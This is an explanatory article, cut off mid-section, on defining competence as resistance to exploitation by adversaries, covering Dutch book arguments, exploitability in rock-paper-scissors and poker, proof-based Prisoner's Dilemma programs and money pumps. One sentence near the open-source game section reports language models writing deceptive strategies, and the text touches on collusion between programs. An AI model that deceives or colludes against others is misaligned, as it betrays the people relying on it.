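# Defining good reasoning as resistance to exploitation by a class of adversaries

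## What it means to define competence by an opponent

Under an adversarial definition of competence, a reasoner, program or player is good enough when no opponent of a stated kind can profit from it, fool it or beat it. The idea is old in probability theory, where Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Cryptographers adopted the same form of definition in the 1980s, game theorists judge strategies by it, and artificial intelligence researchers have since borrowed it.

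A good reasoner can also be defined by listing the properties it should have, which is probably the more natural approach. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) takes both approaches to the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its long list of properties draws on decades of earlier work and includes calibration (about 30% of the statements given a probability of 30% should turn out true), no extreme confidence without a proof, and a probability of about 10% that some far-off digit of π is a 7. Nobody can tell when such a list is complete, and its items can conflict. For example, the requirement that a computer be able to approximate the probabilities rules out a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, who had asked for open-mindedness about unproved statements.

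Garrabrant and colleagues define their own solution in terms of an opponent. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and require that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited stake can make unlimited profit at those prices. They prove that many of the listed properties follow from this one condition, which is the main attraction of the approach. The risk is that the condition allows any fault that no opponent in the class can turn into a profit, including faults that people may care about.

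### What such a definition has to specify

Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the change in cryptography to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private. Before then, cryptographers trusted a scheme if clever people had tried and failed to break it, which is evidence about those people and the attacks they thought of. A definition can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, provided it specifies what the attacker may do and what counts as success.

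Defining competence by an opponent requires specifying five things, which rock-paper-scissors can illustrate. The first is the agent being judged, here a rule for choosing moves. The second is the adversary class, the set of opponents that the definition quantifies over, which might be every possible rule or only the ones somebody has programmed. The third is the moves open to the adversary, including what it may know. Usually it may know the agent's rule but not how the agent's coin flips will land. The fourth is what counts as a loss, such as one point per lost round. The fifth is the time horizon, which could be one round, a thousand rounds or an endless series.

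Whether an agent counts as competent can depend on which opponents it is judged against. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called PiBot that plays a fixed sequence computed from the digits of π. An opponent who only counts how often each move comes up will find nothing to exploit, but one who recognises the digits wins every round.

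When the opponents are computer programs, definitions usually limit their running time, because an attacker with unlimited time can try every key. The customary limit is polynomial time, which means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. For a key of 100 bits, n³ is a million steps, while trying all 2¹⁰⁰ keys takes about 10³⁰. Polynomial time only approximates what is feasible, since n⁵⁰ is also a polynomial and an algorithm that needs n⁵⁰ steps is too slow to use. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularised an alternative that leaves "feasible" undefined. Definitions of this kind quantify how well each particular adversary does, and the user of the scheme decides what is tolerable.

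Definitions of this sort often give the adversary more power than any real opponent has. In the standard test of a blockcipher, a component of many encryption systems, the attacker may ask for the encryption of any text. Rogaway defends this largely on practical grounds, arguing that engineers can build ciphers that seem to meet the requirement and that proofs that assume a cipher meets it are simple.

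### One agent against every adversary

The claim that a single agent is safe from every adversary in the class is stronger than the claim that for every adversary in the class, some agent is safe from it. In rock-paper-scissors without randomness, every move loses to another, so a player who knows the opponent's move in advance can always win, but no single move beats all three. The stronger claim requires the agent to commit before the adversary does. Anyone who publishes a cipher or releases a program is in this position, because the adversary picks an attack afterwards.

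Randomness closes the gap in finite two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, once players may randomise, committing first costs nothing on average. In symbols,

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of v(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of v(π₁, π₂) = v*,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, v is the first player's expected payoff and v* is the value of the game. For rock-paper-scissors, v* is zero. Outside such games the order of the quantifiers can matter a great deal, as it does below for programs that read each other's code.

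### Exploitability

A best response to a strategy is whichever reply earns the most against it. The exploitability of a strategy is what its best response gains over the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write this as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where b(π) is the best response to the agent's strategy π and v is the agent's own expected payoff. Zero means that no opponent can do better than the game itself allows.

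Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who plays rock beats scissors and loses to paper, and so gains s − p per round on average. Playing paper gains r − s, and playing scissors gains p − r. The agent's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. They add up to zero, so the largest cannot be negative, and it equals zero only if all three do, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. Uniform random play is therefore the only unexploitable strategy. An agent that always plays rock loses one point per round to paper. An agent that plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors loses an average of 0.4 points per round to rock.

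Against an opponent who always plays rock, the uniform player wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, so its average score is zero. A player who noticed the pattern would play paper and win every time. The forum post *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* complains that random play breaks even against the worst strategies as well as the best.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much uniform random play gives up in repeated rock-paper-scissors. They collected 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. Against these programs, uniform play averaged 0.00 points a match. Greenberg, which won the second competition and predicts opponents from their past moves, averaged 288.15, and no program in the collection beat it by more than 3.65 points a match on average. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither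 average winnings nor exploitability is enough on its own, and they rank programs by average winnings minus exploitability.

Greenberg's 3.65 calls for some caution because the adversary class has only 43 members. When the researchers trained eight learning algorithms against each program separately, the average loss to the strongest adversary rose from 316 points to 420. Sampling noise aside, exploitability measured by trying opponents is a lower bound, and a better-equipped opponent may raise it.

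Exploitability also ranks agents oddly. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that always resigns. They suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs before it finds the win. Their figures for some deliberately bad players of two-player Texas hold'em show that folding every hand is much safer than acting at random, though it is a poor way to win money. Summed over the two seats, a perfect opponent wins 1.50 big blinds per game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) from a player who always folds and 8.80 from one who acts at random.

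Language models are measurably exploitable as well. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The matching player's equilibrium strategy is an even mix. When Foster made one of that player's prizes eight times the base amount, the models chose the option with the big prize in 95 to 99.7% of replies, about as often as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. In the sample of replies that Foster read, two of the models in every reply calculated the correct mix but still argued for a single choice.

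A random-number tool helped, though some models often didn't use it. To estimate what an opponent could still gain, Foster picked the best fixed reply using half of each model's answers and scored it on the other half. This opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, but Foster detected no gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Being able to state the unexploitable strategy evidently does not ensure that a model will play it.

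### Programs that read each other's code

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with equal probability passes up winnings at a weak opponent's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an overcautious agent can pass up gains that both sides would have shared. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players defect and get 1 each.

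*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. It calls a program unexploitable if the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot, which ignores its input and always defects, is trivially unexploitable. FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it, so it is also unexploitable as long as those axioms prove only truths. Neither program can get less than 1, but two FairBots get 2 each when they play each other, while two DefectBots get 1 each.

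Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each seems to need a proof about the other first. The argument uses a theorem of the logician Martin Löb: if the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", they also prove φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will then cooperate itself. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove φ. The two programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

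A real program cannot search through proofs forever. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a version by Andrew Critch that examines only proofs up to length k. It cooperates with its copy if k is large enough, but how large k must be is an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of such length-limited programs in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. It also notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the game between programs. If both players use DefectBot, neither gains by switching to another program. The same is true if both use Critch's program, so stability does not distinguish mutual cooperation from mutual defection.

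FairBot has a version of the always-rock problem. It cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore's view that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". They answer the worry that this punishes blind trust by arguing that many things in the world fit the role of CooperateBot without deserving any consideration, such as a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker.

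Although one program can be safe from all opponents at once, no program does as well against every opponent as the best program for that opponent would. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

The choice of adversary class matters here too. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. An opponent that defects against everything except FairBot's exact code exploits JustBot. Yet JustBot is safe from a narrower class of opponents, the programs that decide purely by what they can prove about other programs' behaviour, because they treat JustBot and FairBot the same. Real entrants may well include exploiters like the first opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs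 for games like this and found both deceptive and cooperative strategies.

### What unexploitability leaves out

DefectBot is a vacuous solution because it avoids exploitation without doing anything useful. Cryptographers face the same problem. LibreTexts' *How to Write a Security Definition* gives the example of a cipher that turns every message into the same string of zeros. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the message, but the recipient can't read it either. Cryptographers therefore add a separate requirement, called correctness, that decrypting with the right key must return the original message. This requirement doesn't involve an attacker. A definition needs both correctness and security, since a cipher that leaves every message unchanged is correct but offers no security.

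An unexploitable agent is not necessarily competent, so a definition of competence must add something to unexploitability. For a cipher, one extra line supplies much of what is missing, but it is harder to say what to add for players. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three requirements for a program that learns during repeated play. It should come close to the best-response payoff against a specified class of opponents, get at least its security level (the most it can guarantee itself) against anybody else, and get a close to optimal payoff against a copy of itself. An agent like DefectBot fails the third requirement. Somebody still has to specify the class, and Powers and Shoham's own algorithm targets stationary opponents, who play the same mix in every round, as the always-rock player does.

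Profiting from weak opponents while staying safe from strong ones takes care, because a player who leaves the safe strategy to exploit a weakness becomes exploitable too. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors at random but switches to paper once its opponent seems always to play rock. A cunning opponent can play rock until the switch and then play scissors. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) studies methods that try to profit from weak opponents while still guaranteeing the value of the game on average.

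A player can also accept a little exploitability and cap it. The method in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) keeps its exploitability at or below 0.15. It gained 0.209 on average and profited from 13 of 24 test opponents, while equilibrium play profited from none. A player with perfect knowledge of each opponent profited from all 24 and gained 1.169 on average, but was exploitable by as much as 6.11. A simpler method without the cap gained 0.227 and was exploitable by as much as 2.04, so in this test the cap reduced the gain very little.

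## Dutch book arguments: beliefs that no bookmaker can exploit

Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it by the bets a person would accept. A degree of belief between 0 and 1 is now usually called a credence. Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, and de Finetti later developed it in detail. The origin of the name is uncertain, but Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, traces it in print to 1955. He also notes that, unlike at a racetrack, the agent posts the odds and the bookmaker chooses the bets.

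Suppose an agent has credence q in a claim H. A bet on H with stake S costs qS, and pays S if H is true and nothing if H is false. The agent's net result is therefore (1 − q)S if H is true and −qS if H is false.

| H | Agent buys the bet | Agent sells the bet |
|---|---|---|
| True | S − qS | qS − S |
| False | −qS | qS |

With a credence of 0.3 and a stake of $10, the bet costs $3, and the buyer ends up $7 ahead or $3 behind.

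*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt, 1993) describes a contest in which the agent announces its prices and commits to trading at them for stakes of any size. The opponent knows the prices but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. The opponent exploits the agent by making a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. The agent must also be willing to take either side of a bet at the same price. Without this requirement, an agent could avoid any loss by buying bets that pay $1 only for nothing and selling them only for $1, but no one could infer its beliefs from those prices.

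### The theorem and its converse

The argument concerns three laws of probability, and credences that obey all three are called coherent. No credence may be negative. A tautology, a statement true by its logical form (such as "it will rain or it won't"), must have a credence of 1. If A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" must be the sum of the credences in A and in B.

According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets, priced according to those credences, that guarantees the agent a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. The bookmaker sells this agent one bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and another that pays $1 if it is false, for a total of $1.02.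 Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent is certain to lose $0.02. If both credences were 0.49, the bookmaker would instead buy both bets from the agent for $0.98 and collect $1.

The law about sums, called additivity, takes slightly more work to prove. Let A and B be incompatible, and let the agent's prices for $1 bets be a for A, b for B and r for "A or B". Suppose that r is less than a + b. The bookmaker sells the agent the bets on A and on B, and buys the bet on "A or B" from the agent. The agent has now paid a + b and received r. If A is true, the agent collects $1 on the first bet and owes $1 on the third. If B is true, the agent collects $1 on the second and owes $1 on the third. If neither is true, no bet pays. The payouts cancel in every case, which leaves the agent with

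r − a − b < 0.

With prices of 30, 20 and 40 cents, for example, the agent loses 10 cents. If r is greater than a + b, the bookmaker reverses every bet and gains the difference.

A bookmaker needs only one bet to exploit an agent who breaks either of the other two laws. An agent who prices a bet on a tautology at 95 cents will sell it to the bookmaker for that amount, though it always pays $1. An agent who puts a negative price on a bet will pay the bookmaker to take it, though the bet can never cost its new owner anything.

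John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if credences are coherent, no finite set of bets priced at those credences guarantees a loss. Coherent credences amount to giving each possible world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. The price of a set of bets is then the weighted average of what the set pays across the worlds. If the set paid less than its price in every world, that average would be less than the price, which is impossible because the two are equal.

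*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* follows de Finetti in treating both theorems geometrically. Each possible world is a point with a coordinate of 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. For a claim and its negation, the possible worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the line between them. The agent in the encyclopedia's example is at (0.51, 0.51), just off the line, and the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the second point from the first gives the stakes of a losing book, (0.01, 0.01). Scaling these stakes up to $1 each gives the $1.02 purchase again. The same method works for any finite number of claims.

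The argument needs both theorems because a sure loss is a reason to be coherent only if coherence helps avoid it. Hájek's analogy is that people who break any given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to keep the rule, since people who keep it will die too.

De Finetti also described the contest as a game, and Hájek simplifies it. The agent publishes its credences, an opponent called the Dutchman sees them and picks the stakes, and the outcome is then whichever is best for the agent. The Dutchman can always pick stakes of zero, so no agent can guarantee itself a profit. A coherent agent never does worse than zero, so its exploitability is zero. An incoherent agent's exploitability has no upper limit, because doubling the stakes doubles the loss. If the rules cap each stake at $1, the exploitability of the agent with two credences of 0.51 is 2 cents.

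### From a sure loss to irrationality

The theorems are about prices, and the argument needs further premises to reach a conclusion about rational belief. Hájek lays out the usual version:

1. Your credences match your betting prices.
2. If your betting prices break the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
3. If there is such a book, a bookmaker could make you lose come what may.
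4. If a bookmaker could do that, you are irrational.

Only the second of these is a theorem. The first fails in some everyday cases, since a person who needs $1 for the bus home may accept poor odds for a chance of getting it. Defenders can reply that the stakes should be in utility, which measures how much the person values each outcome. But the usual definition of utility relies on a proof that anyone whose preferences follow certain rules acts as if they have coherent credences and maximise expected utility. Hájek points out that this proof is already an argument for coherence, so the Dutch book may no longer be needed.

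*Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen, 2001) raises a deeper problem with tying credences to bets. Credences also explain things that have little to do with choosing. For example, a film character becomes more afraid as he grows more confident that a stranger is in the house, and patients often improve because they are confident that they have taken an effective medicine. Christensen argues that a being with no preferences could still be more or less confident about what the world is like, so it would have credences but no betting prices.

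The step from prices to a sure loss also assumes that anyone who accepts each bet separately will accept them all together. Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, since losing both would mean walking home. The assumption is even less plausible for infinite sets of bets. In an example that Hájek takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number without penalty, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but she will be expelled if she takes them all.

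An incoherent agent can also refuse to bet. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to rule this out by considering situations where the agent must post prices and the opponent dictates the bets. Vineberg grants that coherent prices are prudent if the opponent is also skilled and out for profit, but few real situations are like this. Some decisions do resemble bets that nobody can decline. For example, a person who leaves the umbrella at home has in effect bet against rain. But no opponent chooses these bets to exploit the person's credences, so the combination that guarantees a loss may never come up.

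A sure loss is also not always the worst option. Hájek notes that losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Even if sure losses were always foolish, the beliefs might not be at fault. Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone with incoherent credences. Incoherence would then be a bad idea, but not because the victims reason badly.

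Hájek's "Czech book" objection is that whenever incoherent prices allow a Dutch book, reversing each bet guarantees the agent a profit. For example, the agent with two credences of 0.51 would also sell both bets for a total of $1.02 and pay out exactly $1, gaining 2 cents. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

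Hájek repairs the argument by letting agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent with a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails will then pay 40 cents for a $1 bet on each, for a sure gain of 20 cents. Any agent can therefore make a sure gain, but only an incoherent agent can suffer a sure loss from bets it considers fair or better. This restores the asymmetry between coherent and incoherent agents, but it doesn't make an incoherent agent any more likely to meet a bookmaker who would exploit it.

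### The book as a symptom

Many philosophers respond to these objections by treating the lost money as a vivid illustration of a flaw that exists whether or not anyone bets. They find this reading in Ramsey, who objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the additivity example, the bets on A and on B together pay the same as the single bet on "A or B", yet the agent values the pair at 50 cents and the single bet at 40. Brian Skyrms has defended this reading at length, and Armendt calls the flaw "divided-mind inconsistency". Ramsey grouped this flaw with circular preferences, which expose an agent to a money pump.

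On this reading, it doesn't matter that the agent can refuse to bet or might meet a generous bookmaker. The reading still depends on the assumption that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts, because anyone who rejects that assumption can deny having given the same thing two different values. It also fits some violations of the probability laws badly. Vineberg describes someone who is not fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they haven't heard about the proof. This person is incoherent if the laws require certainty about mathematical truths, but they haven't necessarily given anything two different values.

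Christensen tries to show that the flaw lies in the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. He starts with "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally. He concludes that such an agent's credences are defective if they justify treating each of several bets as fair when the bets together are bound to lose money. He argues that the same credences would be defective in anyone. Vineberg objects that even a simple agent's bets follow from its beliefs and preferences together, so the example can't show that the beliefs alone are at fault.

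Patrick Maher made a related reply to Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who had tried to define a fair bet without mentioning preferences. Maher argued that their definition fails, and it is hard to see how any definition of fairness could avoid some notion of what the agent values. In *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, Weatherson writes that Maher showed that arguments of this kind tend to beg the question against the most interesting opponents of Bayesianism. Weatherson thinks Maher's own argument, which starts from rules about preferences, has the same fault.

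A calculation based on an observation by Brian Hedden shows how the conclusion can slip into the premises. The usual formula for a bet's expected value weights the outcome where H is false by 1 − q, and so assumes that the agent's credence in "not H" is 1 − q. The agent with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 violates that assumption. If this agent weights each outcome by its actual credence, a $1 bet bought at price x has a value of

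0.51(1 − x) − 0.51x,

which is zero when x is 50 cents. The agent would then pay $1 in total for a sure $1 and lose nothing. The Dutch book at $1.02 works only if the agent calculates its prices in a way that already suits coherent credences.

Dutch book arguments still support the claim, which Vineberg accepts, that if an agent's credences guide its choices in the standard way, incoherence is a defect in how it evaluates its options. This doesn't settle whether every thinker has a duty to remove that defect.

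### Beliefs that change over time

Coherence constrains credences at a single moment and so leaves open how they should respond to evidence. The standard rule is conditionalization: on learning E and nothing more, the agent's new credence in A should be

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E),

calculated from the old credences. David Lewis devised a Dutch book for agents who plan to do something else, with the bets spread over time. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book.

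The supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a worked example. An agent has a credence of 1/5 in T and 1/10 in "S and T", so its credence in S given T is 1/2. The agent will soon learn whether T is true, and plans to move its credence in S to 0.6 if it is. The bookmaker first sells the agent a bet for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if T is true. The bookmaker also buys a bet from the agent for 50 cents that pays $1 if S is true and is called off if T is false. If T is true, the bookmaker then sells the agent a new $1 bet on S for 60 cents.

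| Outcome | Bet on T | Conditional bet on S | Later bet on S | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T false | −$0.02 | called off | not offered | −$0.02 |
| T true, S true | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| T true, S false | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

In effect the bookmaker buys the bet on S for 50 cents and sells it back for 60. The small bet on T ensures a profit even when T is false. Skyrms proved a converse theorem for agents who do conditionalize.

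Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument works only if the bookmaker knows the agent's plan in advance, because the opening bets depend on which way the price of S will move. An agent with no plan may still lose by bad luck, but the bookmaker has no strategy that guarantees a loss. J. Dmitri Gallow showed that the possible pieces of evidence must also not overlap, because otherwise even agents who conditionalize can face a diachronic Dutch book.

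Van Fraassen used the same kind of book to defend Reflection, the principle that your credence in A now, supposing that your future credence in A will be r, should be r. Christensen describes a case in which following it would be absurd. Someone has just swallowed a drug whose only effect will be to make them believe, in an hour, that they can fly. They are sensible to think now that they won't be able to fly, but a bookmaker can buy from them, for 1 cent, a bet that pays $1 if they can fly, and sell it back to them in an hour for 99 cents. To be safe from this bookmaker, they would have to believe now that they will be able to fly.

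Christensen concludes that bets placed at different times don't reveal irrationality. A husband and wife who disagree about the odds are jointly open to a Dutch book, but neither needs to be irrational, and Christensen thinks a person's earlier and later selves are in much the same position. This is probably the main objection to diachronic books, but as Vineberg notes, it would also remove the argument against people who plan to violate conditionalization. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, instead treats ordinary and diachronic books alike. Miller argues that both, along with disagreements between peers, require uncorrected Byzantine faults, a computer science term for faults in which part of a system passes on arbitrary values. An ideally rational agent would therefore avoid all three, on Miller's account.

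Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, tries to keep the Dutch book argument for the probability laws while blocking the one for Reflection. On this account, an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as a set of sentences is inconsistent only if no interpretation of their terms makes them all true. Pust (2020), in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, replies that the account fails to support some highly plausible requirements of coherence and doesn't block the argument for Reflection.

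### What a bookmaker with unlimited logic demands

The law about tautologies requires a credence of 1 in every tautology, even one that fills a thousand pages and that nobody has ever checked. A stricter version requires certainty in all logical truths, and a still stricter one in all necessary truths, including those of mathematics. Vineberg explains that an agent who is certain only of tautologies can still suffer a sure loss by betting against a claim like "nothing is both red and green all over". Protecting the agent from every such loss requires a stricter version of the law.

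At its strictest, the law forbids an agent from assigning 10% probability to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, as Garrabrant and colleagues want it to. Suppose the agent prices a $1 bet on that claim at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker with unlimited computing power buys the bet and makes 90 cents. If it isn't, the bookmaker sells the bet and makes 10 cents. Either way the profit is certain, since the digit could not have been different. To avoid a certain loss, the agent must assign probability 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't.

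Kennedy and Chihara (1979), in *The Dutch book argument*, argue that incoherent credences can be rational even when incoherent betting prices are not. Suppose an agent must post a price on a statement it knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A price of 50 cents on a $1 bet exposes it to a certain loss of 50 cents. If it guesses by posting $0 or $1, it loses nothing when right and $1 when wrong. Guessing is the only way to avoid a sure loss, but a credence of 0.5 may better reflect the agent's evidence.

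Kennedy and Chihara also point out that making the book might require the bookmaker to know a very complicated logical truth. Computer science makes this precise. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/(n + 1) in each of n statements, and each statement describes a pattern of three yes-or-no facts, such as "Ann is in, Bob is out and Cy is in". For a total of n/(n + 1) dollars, which is less than $1, the bookmaker can buy a bet on each statement that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the statements are the eight possible patterns for Ann, Bob and Cy, exactly one must be true, so the bookmaker pays about 89 cents and is certain to receive $1.

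With hundreds of statements about a hundred people, it is much harder to tell whether the purchase is safe. The bookmaker has to know whether any arrangement of the facts makes all the statements false at once. This is the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time method, and checking every arrangement would mean going through 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Deciding whether a list of credences in compound statements is coherent is also NP-complete. The check is easy if the agent lists a probability for every arrangement, since the probabilities only have to be non-negative and add up to 1, but that list has 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

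A bookmaker with unlimited computing power can therefore exploit every reasoner with limited computing power who is unsure about mathematics. Hájek accepts that the argument's ideal suits logically omniscient agents and not humans. Richard Pettigrew suggests counting only losses that occur in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell, which would allow a 10% credence about the digit of π. But an agent who overlooks a contradiction may then escape criticism too. Another option is to limit what the bookmaker can compute, as Garrabrant and colleagues do with their polynomial-time traders.

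### Coherent and wrong

The bookmaker knows all of logic but, by definition, has no more information about the world than the agent has. Coherence therefore tightly constrains the agent's credences in theorems but constrains its credences about facts very little. For example, an agent could have a credence of 0 in each of a hundred unrelated facts and 1 in each of their negations. If its other credences match, they describe a possible world, though not the actual one, so they are coherent, and by the converse theorem no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from the agent. Somebody who knew the facts could win every bet, but Hájek explains that this would not be a Dutch book, because the agent would lose in the actual circumstances but not in all possible ones.

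Conditionalization may not help such an agent. If P(A) is 0, then P(A and E) is also 0 for any evidence E, so the agent's credence in A stays at 0 whatever it learns. Less extreme credences can also be unresponsive to evidence. Suppose an agent thinks that each day has a 90% chance of rain, independently of all the others, in a place where it rains on one day in ten. Because the agent regards the days as independent, conditionalizing on a year of mostly dry weather leaves its forecast for tomorrow at 90%. A local who sells this agent a $1 bet on rain every morning for 90 cents will make an average of 80 cents a day, or $292 a year. The agent is still coherent, because the local would have lost $36.50 if it had rained every day.

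A definition that counts average losses as well as sure ones can catch some of these errors. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves a version of the theorem that replaces possible worlds with objective chances. Suppose an agent knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 40% or 60%, but has a credence of 0.9 in heads. The agent is coherent and might win any particular bet. But it will pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads, which is worth at most 60 cents, so its expected loss is at least 30 cents a toss whichever of the two chances is correct.

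## Money pumps: preferences that no trader can exploit

An agent whose beliefs are accurate can still be exploited if its preferences form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a job candidate and three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them than the difference in rank. The candidate holds A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

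| Exchange | Candidate now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
| B for A | A | $60 |

The candidate prefers each new contract to the one they give up, yet ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The dean can then start again, so the loss has no upper limit if the candidate keeps trading. Philosophers call this a money pump. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the argument in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The argument works only if anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a little to get it, because a candidate who never paid would lose nothing.

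### Agents that look ahead

The dean's scheme fails if the candidate knows all the offers in advance. A candidate who accepted B would then pay to trade it for A, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. The candidate prefers C to that outcome, and therefore buys C for $20 and stops. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first in this way is called backward induction.

A different order of offers defeats it. Suppose the dean first offers to go away for $20, leaving the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if they refuse that too, C for free. Accepting any offer ends the offers, and a candidate who refuses all three keeps A. The candidate would accept the last offer, because they prefer C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, and they prefer B, so they would accept B. This means that refusing to pay the $20 would leave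 them with B. They prefer A minus $20 to B, so they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* introduced this design to fix a weakness in an earlier one, which assumed that agents keep trusting their own rationality even after making an irrational choice. The new design doesn't need that assumption because the rational choice at each step ends the trading.

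The argument also needs a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which says that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still reachable. Without it, the candidate could decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer this candidate would have to keep A while preferring C, and that having made a plan earlier is no reason to do that. Gustafsson also assumes that being rational can't be a matter of luck, so it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a dean. This makes the argument's claim about rationality more demanding than a claim about which preferences are useful to have.

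An endless series of offers can cause trouble even for agents with faultless preferences, as in the example of Eve and the apple. In the money-pump version, a trader adds a dollar with each offer, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the agent accepts every offer. Gustafsson argues that an agent who looks ahead can't be rationally required to accept them all, because if it were, it would foresee that accepting the first offer leads to a loss. But wherever the agent stops, it gives up a dollar it could have had. Gustafsson therefore doesn't count passing up a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, only paying for what one could have kept.

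### From cycles to expected utility

Avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility, which is how economists usually define rational choice. An expected-utility maximiser acts as if it gave each outcome o a number u(o) and ranked each gamble X by

EU(X) = Σ P(o) u(o),

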